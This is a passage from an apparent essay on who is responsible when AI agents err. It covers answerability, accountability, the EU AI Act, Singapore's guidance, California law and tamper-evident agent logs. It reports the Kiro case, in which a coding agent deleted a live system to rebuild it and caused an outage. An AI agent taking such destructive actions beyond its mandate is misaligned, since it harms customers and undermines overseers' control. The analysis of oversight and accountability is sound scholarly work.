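All of these are answers, including the denial and the claim of exemption. If the clerk's job really was only to check amounts, the clerk has answered the question, and the company should ask the treasury team. If nobody had the job of checking bank details, the manager who divided up the work has to explain why.

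The difference between a justification and an excuse affects what the company should do next. If the clerk rang the supplier using the phone number in the company's records, but the fraudster had tampered with that number, the clerk did the job well and the company needs to protect its records. If the clerk missed the changed account number because the screen didn't show the old one, the check failed and will probably fail again until someone changes the screen.

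### "The system recommended it"

An overseer who has approved an agent's mistake may well say that the system recommended it. The overseer presumably means that the recommendation was a good reason to approve, not merely that it led to the approval, as hunger might have.

Sometimes a recommendation is a good reason to act. People rely on instruments and experts they don't fully understand, and a system with a good record on similar cases can deserve some trust. But *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users who defer to an AI system must still be ready to step in when there is evidence that it is mistaken or operating outside its domain. So the clerk would need some grounds for trusting the agent on invoices like this one, and would need to have looked for warning signs such as a new account number, which is hard to do in nine seconds.

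Relying on the agent's recommendation is a further problem when the person's job is to check it. The company asks a human to approve the 60 largest payments because it doesn't want to rely on the agent alone. If the clerk approves an invoice only because the agent recommended it, the approval adds nothing to the agent's assessment. The recommendation may be a reason to think it's genuine, but it can't show that the clerk checked the invoice.

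Saying that the system recommended the payment works better as part of an excuse. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* cites research in which automated advice changed how people weighed evidence and led them to rely too heavily on the advice, even when they kept formal authority over the decision. A clerk who had never heard of this tendency, had no access to the supplier's earlier invoices and had nine seconds to decide has a fairly good excuse, but it rests mostly on the missing information and the lack of time. A clerk with four minutes and full records could also truthfully say that the system recommended the payment, but that would excuse very little.

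The clerk may also hope to pass the question on to someone else, which often works with people. If a colleague in purchasing says that an invoice is genuine, the colleague becomes committed to defending that statement, and the clerk can refer the manager to them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a chatbot's statements leave a responsibility gap, because an assertion normally creates commitments that one party owes to another. The chapter also argues that the leading accounts of chatbots as proxies, which speak for someone else, do not close this gap. If that is right, the clerk can't assume that anyone is committed to defending the agent's statement that the invoice is genuine. But if the manager had told the clerk to rely on the bank details that the agent displayed, the manager would have personally given an assurance and could be asked to defend it.

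The reply is weaker still when the banker gives it to an applicant refused a loan. The applicant wants to know what counted against them but learns only where the advice came from. The banker wouldn't need to understand the model's inner workings to give a better answer. It might be enough to say that the applicant had missed four payments in the past year and that the bank's own records show why this matters. If the banker can't find out what counted against the applicant, the applicant can reasonably ask the people who chose the system why they thought it acceptable to refuse loans in this way.

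## Accountability: who may be blamed or sanctioned

People who ask for reasons often want to act on the answer. If the clerk explains the payment badly, the manager may shout at the clerk, stop a bonus or end the clerk's contract. In a passage that Smith quotes, Shoemaker says that a person is accountable if others may hold them to account for flouting "relationship-defining demands", and that holding someone to account means sanctioning them. For him, sanctions range from an angry remark to public shaming and physical harm. A person who is merely answerable faces a milder response. Others assess the person's reasons, and may think less of the person or treat them differently from then on.

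### Carnations and an affair

Shoemaker illustrates the difference with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, Martha hints before each anniversary at the present she would like, more heavily every year, but George misses every hint and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and no longer looks forward to the day. In the other, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him.

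According to Shoemaker, Martha blames George for both the carnations and the affairs. She is only disappointed about the carnations, keeps it to herself and wants no sanction, because George has fallen short of what she hoped for from the marriage. She resents the affairs and wants to punish him for them, because he has broken one of the minimal demands of marriage. Shoemaker concludes that she holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs.

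Smith replies that George is answerable in the same sense in both stories. The carnations show how little importance he gives to his wife's tastes, and the affairs show how little he gives to being faithful. Both reflect his judgments about reasons, though the affairs are much worse. She then changes the anniversary story so that Martha loses patience and resentfully tells George that she doesn't like carnations. Martha is now sanctioning him, so on the view Smith is answering, he should have become accountable. But George and his conduct are unchanged, and Smith sees no reason why Martha's reaction should decide which kind of responsibility he bears.

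This counts against the idea that sanctions define a separate kind of responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the other half of Shoemaker's definition, because most marriages demand faithfulness but not the right choice of flowers, however Martha reacts. Still, a difference between demands doesn't show that there are two kinds of responsibility. Someone who forgets a promise to bring dessert and someone who breaks a promise to repay a loan have failed in very different ways, yet both seem responsible in the same sense. Smith seems to be right, at least about these cases.

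There may nevertheless be two ways of *holding* people responsible. Macnamara (2009), in *Holding others responsible*, separates "deep moral appraisal" from "holding responsible as accountability", and argues that philosophers have mostly studied what it is to be responsible and neglected what people do when they hold each other responsible. Martha could hold George responsible in one of these ways for the carnations and in the other for the affairs, even though he is responsible in the same way for both.

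### What the clerk can be blamed for

If Smith is right, people can justifiably be blamed only for what reflects their judgment. Suppose the company's software records an approval in the clerk's name whenever the clerk fails to object within nine seconds. The clerk is busy with another invoice when the time runs out, and the payment goes to the fraudster. This approval reflects no judgment of the clerk's about the invoice, so the clerk has no reasons to defend, and the company has no grounds for sanctioning the clerk for it. Shoemaker's view wouldn't justify the sanction either, because he thinks accountability has stricter conditions than answerability.

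The clerk who clicks through 60 invoices in nine minutes is a harder case. The clerk did judge it acceptable to work at the pace the manager set, and the manager's own boss might reasonably ask about that judgment. But if the screen showed only a name and an amount, the clerk made no judgment about the bank details. It could be fair to criticize the clerk mildly for going along with the quota, but not to penalize the clerk for accepting false bank details.

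Smith treats the appropriate severity of blame as a further question. It can depend on how serious the failure was, the relationship between the two people and perhaps the blamer's moral standing. For example, the manager who set the quota has little standing to shout at the clerk for rushing.

A company might still want a rule that whoever approves a fraudulent payment loses that year's bonus. It could say the rule assigns no blame and only encourages clerks to be careful, much as liability law sometimes makes a company pay without finding it at fault. This defence works only if being more careful would help clerks catch fraud. A clerk who cannot see the supplier's old account number will approve fraudulent payments about as often with the rule as without it.

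### Explaining to a body that can impose consequences

The idea of public accountability comes from scholars of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be one person, such as a minister, or a body such as a court or an audit office. These scholars ask whether such a relationship exists before asking whether anyone deserves blame. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his description also fits a company that has to explain its payment checks to a regulator.

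For Bovens, accountability requires every step to be possible. If the company posted its agent's logs on a website, it would be transparent, but nobody in particular would have to examine them, and Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability. He would also not count a hearing that could have no consequences for the company. He argues that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information, though some scholars think that explaining and debating are enough. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and partly because a forum may judge the actor favourably and reward it. Consequences can also include bad publicity.

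Bovens distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes orders, rules and incentives that direct people in advance. Accountability, in his sense, concerns what they have already done, though expecting questions may make them behave better beforehand. By this definition, the clerk's approval is a control, and it becomes part of an accountability arrangement only if somebody later has to explain it to a forum that can judge the explanation.

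A forum looking into the 48,000 euros would also have to decide whom to question. Bovens describes four strategies for such cases:

- treat the company as a single actor and leave aside who did what;
- start at the top, so that the finance director takes the blame in public and questions subordinates in private;
- hold any member of the department responsible for what the department did;
- judge each person on their own contribution.

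He thinks the last is morally the most adequate when a forum imposes penalties. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it makes a substantial difference whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them, or only processed data as a statistician.

The finance director might therefore resign over a payment they had never heard of. The resignation may satisfy the forum, and the director may have accepted this risk with the job, but it doesn't show that the director did anything wrong. Conversely, a clerk who deserves blame for fraud will face no forum if nobody notices it.

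### Four gaps and what oversight could do about them

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. Its term "culpability" is close to Shoemaker's accountability, whereas "moral accountability" is a duty to explain one's reasons to others, which is roughly answerability. "Active responsibility" concerns what people ought to promote or prevent in the future. The last column of the table applies this scheme to human oversight.

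| Gap | What goes wrong | Their example | What oversight could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | People have legitimate excuses for the harm | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent | A person with a real chance to prevent the harm |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Records and explanations that the person can use |
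| Public accountability | Public bodies cannot explain themselves to a forum | A government that relies on private AI systems | Evidence for the forum, if one exists |
| Active responsibility | People do not see their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits | A defined duty, with the training and authority to carry it out |

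Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways blame can go wrong. One is scapegoating, where people blame someone who had no fair chance to avoid the wrong. The other is impunity, where nobody can legitimately be blamed for an avoidable accident because no single person had everything needed to prevent it. For example, a car company's managers may have the technical means to prevent crashes but lack the motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but lack the skills. An organisation that responds to impunity by adding an overseer who also lacks the skills replaces impunity with scapegoating.

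Better explanations from the system do not settle who is culpable. An explanation might be available only after the event and only to a few experts, and people can be culpable without one. For example, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a military commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable if they knowingly send an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians.

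The public accountability gap is harder to close from inside an organisation. Officials who dealt directly with citizens used to have considerable discretion. When software takes over their decisions, much of that discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees and who may work for a private contractor. Requiring an official to approve each decision attaches a public servant's name to it, but this does not help a citizen challenge the decision if the official cannot explain how the programmers translated the law into software.

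Oversight may contribute most to active responsibility, because it can give someone the job of preventing harm. But being given the job does not ensure that a person can do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Similarly, the clerk may know that someone should check the bank details but lack the nerve to hold up 60 payments.

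### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had little control over how it behaved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology, which can happen by accident as well as by design.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed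 full and misled them. The plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks and chose not to shut down the reactor. The operators could explain why they turned off the pumps, but not why the control room lacked the right instrument, because other people had designed it.

Elish opens her article with a more recent death. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Authorities said Vasquez was streaming a show on a phone, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. The defence said Vasquez was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees. Fox News also reported that the car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but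 failed to determine that she was heading into its path. The car neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads.

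Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat. US crash investigators named the failure to monitor the road as the main cause, according to Motor Authority. If the authorities were right about the show, Vasquez decided that watching it mattered more than watching the road, and is answerable for that judgment. If the defence was right, Vasquez was looking at a work app, which might be a better excuse, depending on what Uber expected its drivers to read while the car was moving.

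On either account, Vasquez could not answer for the software's mistake or for the decision to test it on a public road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber deliberately tested features that were not yet safe, and that Arizona's authorities allowed it to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities share some of the blame and owe Herzberg's family and the public an explanation. The final charge of endangerment therefore seems fairer than the original charge of homicide. Endangerment concerns exposing someone to a risk, which describes a driver's looking away more closely than homicide does.

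People can therefore sanction someone for things that person cannot answer for. Smith considers any blame that goes beyond the person's own judgments a mistake. Under Bovens's definition, a trial or inquiry that imposes such blame may still be a working form of accountability, because he asks only whether the actor had to explain themselves and could face consequences.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply Elish's idea to AI agents. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost access to the tool for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Its rule that two people must approve such changes covered human engineers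 but not the agent.

Medsker and Virmani conclude that the engineer took the blame for something no human could have stopped. That is true of the deletion once it had begun, but somebody granted the permissions and somebody left the agent out of the approval rule. Those people, who may or may not include the engineer, can be asked why. "User error" is a poor description if it stops anyone from finding out why. Medsker and Virmani report no penalty for the engineer, so the case shows how an organisation can blame a user but is not evidence of a sanction.

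They also think Elish's idea leaves out that human workers often correct an automated system's mistakes before they cause harm, and that the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the clerk stops five false invoices in a year and approves a sixth, the company may well remember only the sixth.

### Could the agent itself be accountable?

If the nearest human is often the wrong person to blame, one alternative is to blame the machine. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) draws on Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions to argue that people could hold AI systems responsible in some ways. Tigard starts from how people hold others responsible, rather than expanding the idea of moral agency to include machines.

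On this approach, accountability is the easiest of the three notions to apply to AI systems. People can sanction a system by correcting or restricting it, and it may behave better afterwards. Tigard links this to the idea that an artificial agent could develop morally "bottom-up". He also notes that people fine corporations, although a corporation is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would. He concedes that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to each other, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans.

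Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), replies that holding something responsible does not make it responsible. Suppose officials in China arrest a tourist as a spy and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. Even if state television reports the arrest and over a billion people blame the tourist, the tourist still isn't a spy and doesn't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, whatever people say about them.

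The example shows that blame can be mistaken, however many people share it. But it may not refute Tigard, who could reply that our practices of blame already include a rule against blaming people for things they didn't do. The billion accusers would then be breaking a rule of their own practice. Champagne's argument also needs the claim that only something with a mind can be a proper target of blame, and much of his support for that claim comes from how people usually think. For example, patients want a real nurse, not a convincing impostor.

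Champagne also objects specifically to applying each of the three notions to robots. If a robot has no mental states, its conduct can't express values or cares, so nothing is attributable to it in Watson's sense. On answerability, Champagne cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that produced the most trusted explanations were not necessarily those that contributed most to its performance. A robot might therefore give a persuasive reason that had little to do with its action. This alone can't rule out answerability, since Haidt's work suggests that people often do the same. But Champagne adds that a robot may report the goal it is pursuing without understanding why the goal is worth pursuing. On accountability, he agrees with the philosopher Robert Sparrow that punishment requires a target that can suffer, which a robot can't.

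*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects on different grounds, arguing that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires because they are engineered. If that is right, even a robot that could suffer would not be morally responsible.

The company can sensibly stop its invoice agent from paying any account it has not paid before, whether or not anyone calls this a sanction. But if the company said it had held the agent accountable, the supplier might reasonably ask what consequences the people who set the quota had faced. Air Canada similarly tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot in a case that Medsker and Virmani describe. The chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected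 the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

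## What laws and guidance say human oversight is for

The tribunal could order Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake without finding an employee to blame. The victim of an AI system's error can therefore claim compensation even if no human oversaw the system, and lawmakers who require overseers usually do so for another reason. The EU's AI Act requires oversight in order to prevent harm. Singapore's guidance on agents also treats oversight as a way to keep humans accountable.

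### The stated aim in the EU

Many duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", including risks from foreseeable misuse. The article does not specify who is responsible if a risk turns into harm.

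The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

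The first three abilities on this list concern knowledge and the last two concern control, so they closely resemble the two conditions that philosophers set for blame. A recruiter who had all five and still let an agent reject every applicant over 50 would have few excuses. Of the three notions of responsibility, Article 14 is therefore closest to accountability, because it helps create the conditions under which blaming an overseer could be fair. But overseers also need these abilities to prevent harm, which is reason enough to require them. The article also doesn't oblige overseers to use these abilities, nor does it specify what should happen to those who don't.

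A stricter check applies to remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Requiring two people has the obvious benefit of reducing false matches, and it suggests that lawmakers wanted more than somebody to hold responsible, since one person would have been enough for that.

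The Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk. One that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The company in the invoice case therefore probably has no duty under Article 14 to have the clerk check anything. It chose to have the clerk check, and it has to decide for itself what the approvals are for.

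Article 14 does not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), says that a system for a listed use that is on the market before December 2027 must meet the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them. Nannini and colleagues point out that agents can drift in their behaviour while in use, so it may be hard to tell when an agent has changed enough to count as substantially modified.

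### Logs, competent overseers and explanations

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The purposes it lists are identifying risks, tracking a system's performance once it is on the market, and helping deployers monitor it. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to cooperate with the authorities. Logging is closest to causal attribution, which is not one of the three notions of responsibility. It may also help an authority hold a company publicly accountable, if the authority can use the logs to answer its questions.

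Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement comes closest to accountability, but it makes the company accountable, not the overseer, and only for how it staffs the job. A company could break the rule by appointing an untrained junior even if nothing went wrong, or comply fully even if its well-trained overseer missed a serious mistake. Deployers are free to organise their own resources, but if the rule covered the invoice agent, nine minutes for 60 invoices would be hard to defend as adequate support.

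Other parts of the article are also meant to prevent harm. For instance, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 86, on the right to an explanation, comes closest to answerability. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system for one of the listed uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In Hohfeld's terms, the law gives them a power over the deployer but not over the individual overseer.

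An explanation may still fall short of a justification. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that the agent ranked 300 people on their experience, that the applicant came 212th, and that a recruiter interviewed the top 20. This describes the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't defend the choice to rank people by experience or explain why the recruiter trusted the ranking. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, asks for more than this in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. On both views, an explanation matters partly because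 it can lead to accountability.

It is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 at present. Going by the application dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

None of these articles requires a decision to be attributable to anyone in Watson's sense. The warning about automation bias comes closest, since it encourages overseers to think for themselves. But an employer could follow all four and still send a rejection that expressed nobody's view of the applicant.

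### Accountability in Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for agents is non-binding guidance, but it claims more for oversight than the AI Act does. According to IMDA, "organisations and humans remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents" that they deploy. The framework says this accountability is difficult because agents behave less predictably than fixed workflows, several firms may supply parts of the system, and people come to over-trust agents that have worked well. It recommends allocating responsibilities clearly and designing meaningful human oversight.

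The suggested allocation starts well above the overseer, with senior leaders, who decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users are responsible for using them properly. In one case study, the accounting firm PwC uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Specialists check and approve each draft, but a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable oversight. In the invoice case, the use case owner would have to explain the quota.

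The meaning of "remain accountable" in IMDA's framework isn't obvious, but it seems to include a good deal of answerability. If a company is accountable for its agents whatever it does, oversight can't be what makes it accountable. Yet the framework treats over-trust as a threat to accountability. Over-trust wouldn't be a threat if being accountable only meant facing the consequences, because a clerk who approved everything would be just as accountable as a careful one. It is a threat only if being accountable also involves judging for yourself and being able to defend your judgment.

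Some of the practical advice supports this reading. For high-risk actions, a company can require the overseer to write a justification before approving or rejecting. IMDA also recommends tracking how often overseers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond, because few rejections or very quick responses may mean that they are approving requests without thinking. Such tracking would presumably have flagged the nine-second response to the 48,000-euro payment. Users should also get enough information from organisations to hold them accountable, which is closer to public accountability.

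Other recommendations are plainly about safety, such as that an agent's action should fail by default if no human is available to approve it. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accountability depends on a person watching, and fits better with the idea that leaders are accountable for deciding which actions need human oversight.

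### Liability without an overseer

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule applies whether a human approved the action or nobody was watching. If the unpaid supplier sued the invoice company in California, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

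*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that plaintiffs still have to prove their case. Technology and business groups feared that courts might exclude any evidence about the AI system, including evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability. This leaves room for a version of Matthias's gap, because a company may still escape liability by showing that it could not have foreseen what its agent did.

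The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument the bill prohibits, though Air Canada had tried a similar one. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said its purpose was to ensure accountability when AI causes harm. In practice, that means a company or person may have to pay damages. This is much nearer to accountability than to answerability, since a company can pay without giving the victim any reasons.

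In its analysis, the committee treats human oversight only as a safety matter, warning that relying on AI in critical infrastructure without adequate oversight could lead to cascading failures. Oversight could still become relevant in a lawsuit, because California law generally makes people liable for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. A company that gave its clerk nine seconds per invoice might struggle to show that it had taken such care.

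### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without stating what the human is supposed to do. They list nine roles the human might have, and one person can have several at once. The table gives an example of each role, mostly adapted from theirs.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
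|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adjust for unusual cases | A doctor changes a risk estimate for a patient who refuses blood transfusions |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | A manager explains a dismissal |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person the decision affects | A judge passes sentence, even if software could predict reoffending better |
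| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A doctor makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software |

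The justificatory role corresponds roughly to answerability, and the accountability role to accountability. No role corresponds to attributability. Most of the other roles have little to do with responsibility, and some, such as keeping a driver employed, also have little to do with safety.

Different roles require different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions must understand how the system reached them but need not be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues think that a person can legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An organisation that merely wants a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame, may only need someone to be present.

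A person can therefore do one of these jobs reasonably well and another badly. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the accusations that a human had reviewed. The reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. The figures don't show whether any reviewer could have told a wrongly accused person why the state suspected them.

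Crootof and colleagues examined the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which gave human oversight almost the same stated aim as it has now. They inferred that oversight's purposes were partly corrective and partly dignitary. Protecting health and safety mostly means catching errors, but protecting fundamental rights can also mean treating people with respect. They found it odd that the Act handles the protection of these rights in the same way as product safety.

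### The objection that oversight is only a safety measure

A defender of Article 14 might argue that oversight is meant to prevent harm, so it is a mistake to ask which kind of responsibility it secures. A lifeguard who stops people from drowning hasn't failed because the pool's owner is no more answerable than before. Likewise, overseers have done their job if they prevent enough harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticizes such policies but also describes oversight as a way for governments to prevent the harms of algorithms while keeping the benefits. The defender could leave explanations to Article 86 and compensation to the courts.

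The defender could add that looking for someone to blame can hinder safety. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues describe how a new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station was in control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. It decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls only after surveying its crews. An inquiry aimed only at preventing another collision would probably have examined the screens first.

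This objection seems right about Article 14 itself. If overseers prevent most wrongful rejections of job applicants, they have largely achieved the article's stated aim, even if none of them can explain a particular rejection. Accountability is not part of that aim, so it would be unfair to call this result a failure of accountability.

But many people who defend oversight do appeal to responsibility. IMDA does so explicitly, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* reports the view that keeping a human in the loop is an attempt to preserve human agency and accountability. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) makes "clear and just human lines of accountability" the first condition for using AI in government. The framework is meant to avoid "ethics sinks", arrangements in which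 responsibility disappears because people treat an AI system as if it could bear some of it.

In the traditional bureaucracy that Schmitz and Bryson describe, officials who follow the rules carry little or no blame for what they do at work. In exchange, the organisation can trace responsibility upwards to elected politicians, which is part of what makes its power legitimate. Their argument depends on this chain of responsibility, not on blaming the official nearest the decision. An overseer who caught every error but left a break in the chain would not satisfy them. Asking which kind of responsibility oversight secures is therefore a way to check whether this defence of it works.

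Schmitz and Bryson also connect responsibility with safety. They think accountability encourages good behaviour and steady improvement because people respond to rewards and penalties. Someone who cares only about safety could accept this and treat accountability as a tool for making systems safer. They would then have to ask what the overseer can see and change, since penalties can't make a clerk catch fraud that doesn't show on the screen.

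Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, which raises a further difficulty. A rejected applicant may have an interest in being able to contest the decision, and a low error rate does not satisfy that interest. The defender can answer that Article 86 exists for this purpose and that the overseer need not be the one to explain. That is a good legal answer, but in practice the employer needs a source for its explanation, and the overseer may be the only human who looked at the application.

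Lawmakers also can't control how others treat an overseer after something goes wrong. If a child drowns, the parents will ask where the lifeguard was, whatever the pool's reasons for hiring one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should consider how each one works when assigning responsibility, to avoid scapegoating. If the invoice company gives the clerk nine seconds because the check is only meant to catch obvious errors, it shouldn't later treat the clerk's approval as accepting responsibility for the whole payment.

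## What logs of an agent's actions establish

When the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid the 48,000 euros, the company will probably look at the log first. In the invoice case, the log has so far been assumed to be complete and accurate, but many logs leave things out, and someone with a motive may have altered one. A log records events, so it helps most with causal attribution. If it records enough, it can also help to check the reasons people give afterwards.

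### Tamper-evident records

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes logging software for agents that people run on their own computers. Each entry records who acted, the kind of action, what it affected, the details of the request and the time. In the invoice log, one entry might record that the agent asked the bank to send 48,000 euros to a particular account. Another might record that the clerk approved the request nine seconds after it appeared on the screen.

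In an ordinary database, an administrator could change the nine seconds to ninety without leaving a trace. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and finding two texts with the same code is impractical. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it. To hide a change to the nine seconds, an administrator would have to recompute the codes of all the later entries, and the last code would no longer match a copy an auditor saved earlier.

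Zhang uses a Merkle tree instead. The software computes a code for each entry, then a code for each pair of codes, and repeats the pairing until a single code, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company only has to supply the codes that link it to the root. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof consists of 14 codes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A separate proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so nobody has removed or rewritten the old entries.

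These methods work only if somebody outside the company keeps an earlier code for comparison. Zhang's software stops an agent from rewriting its own history, but a person with full control of the computer could edit the entries and build a new tree from them. The invoice company has that control over its own computers, so the supplier would have more reason to trust the log if the company sent the root to an outside auditor every evening.

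None of this can show that an entry was true when it was made. If a colleague used the clerk's password, the log will preserve the clerk's name instead of the colleague's.

### The auditor's verdict

Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor should be able to reach about an agent's action, and work out what properties the record needs to support it. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where each symbol stands for the answer to a question and each answer depends on a different property of the record. The last column applies their scheme to the invoice.

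| Symbol | Property of the record | The auditor's question | What the invoice log would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | The amount and the account number, as well as the fact that a payment took place |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any earlier attempts to get the same invoice approved |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | Every detail on which the company's rules depend |
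| r | Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The links from the payment back to the agent, its tools and the person who set its task |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

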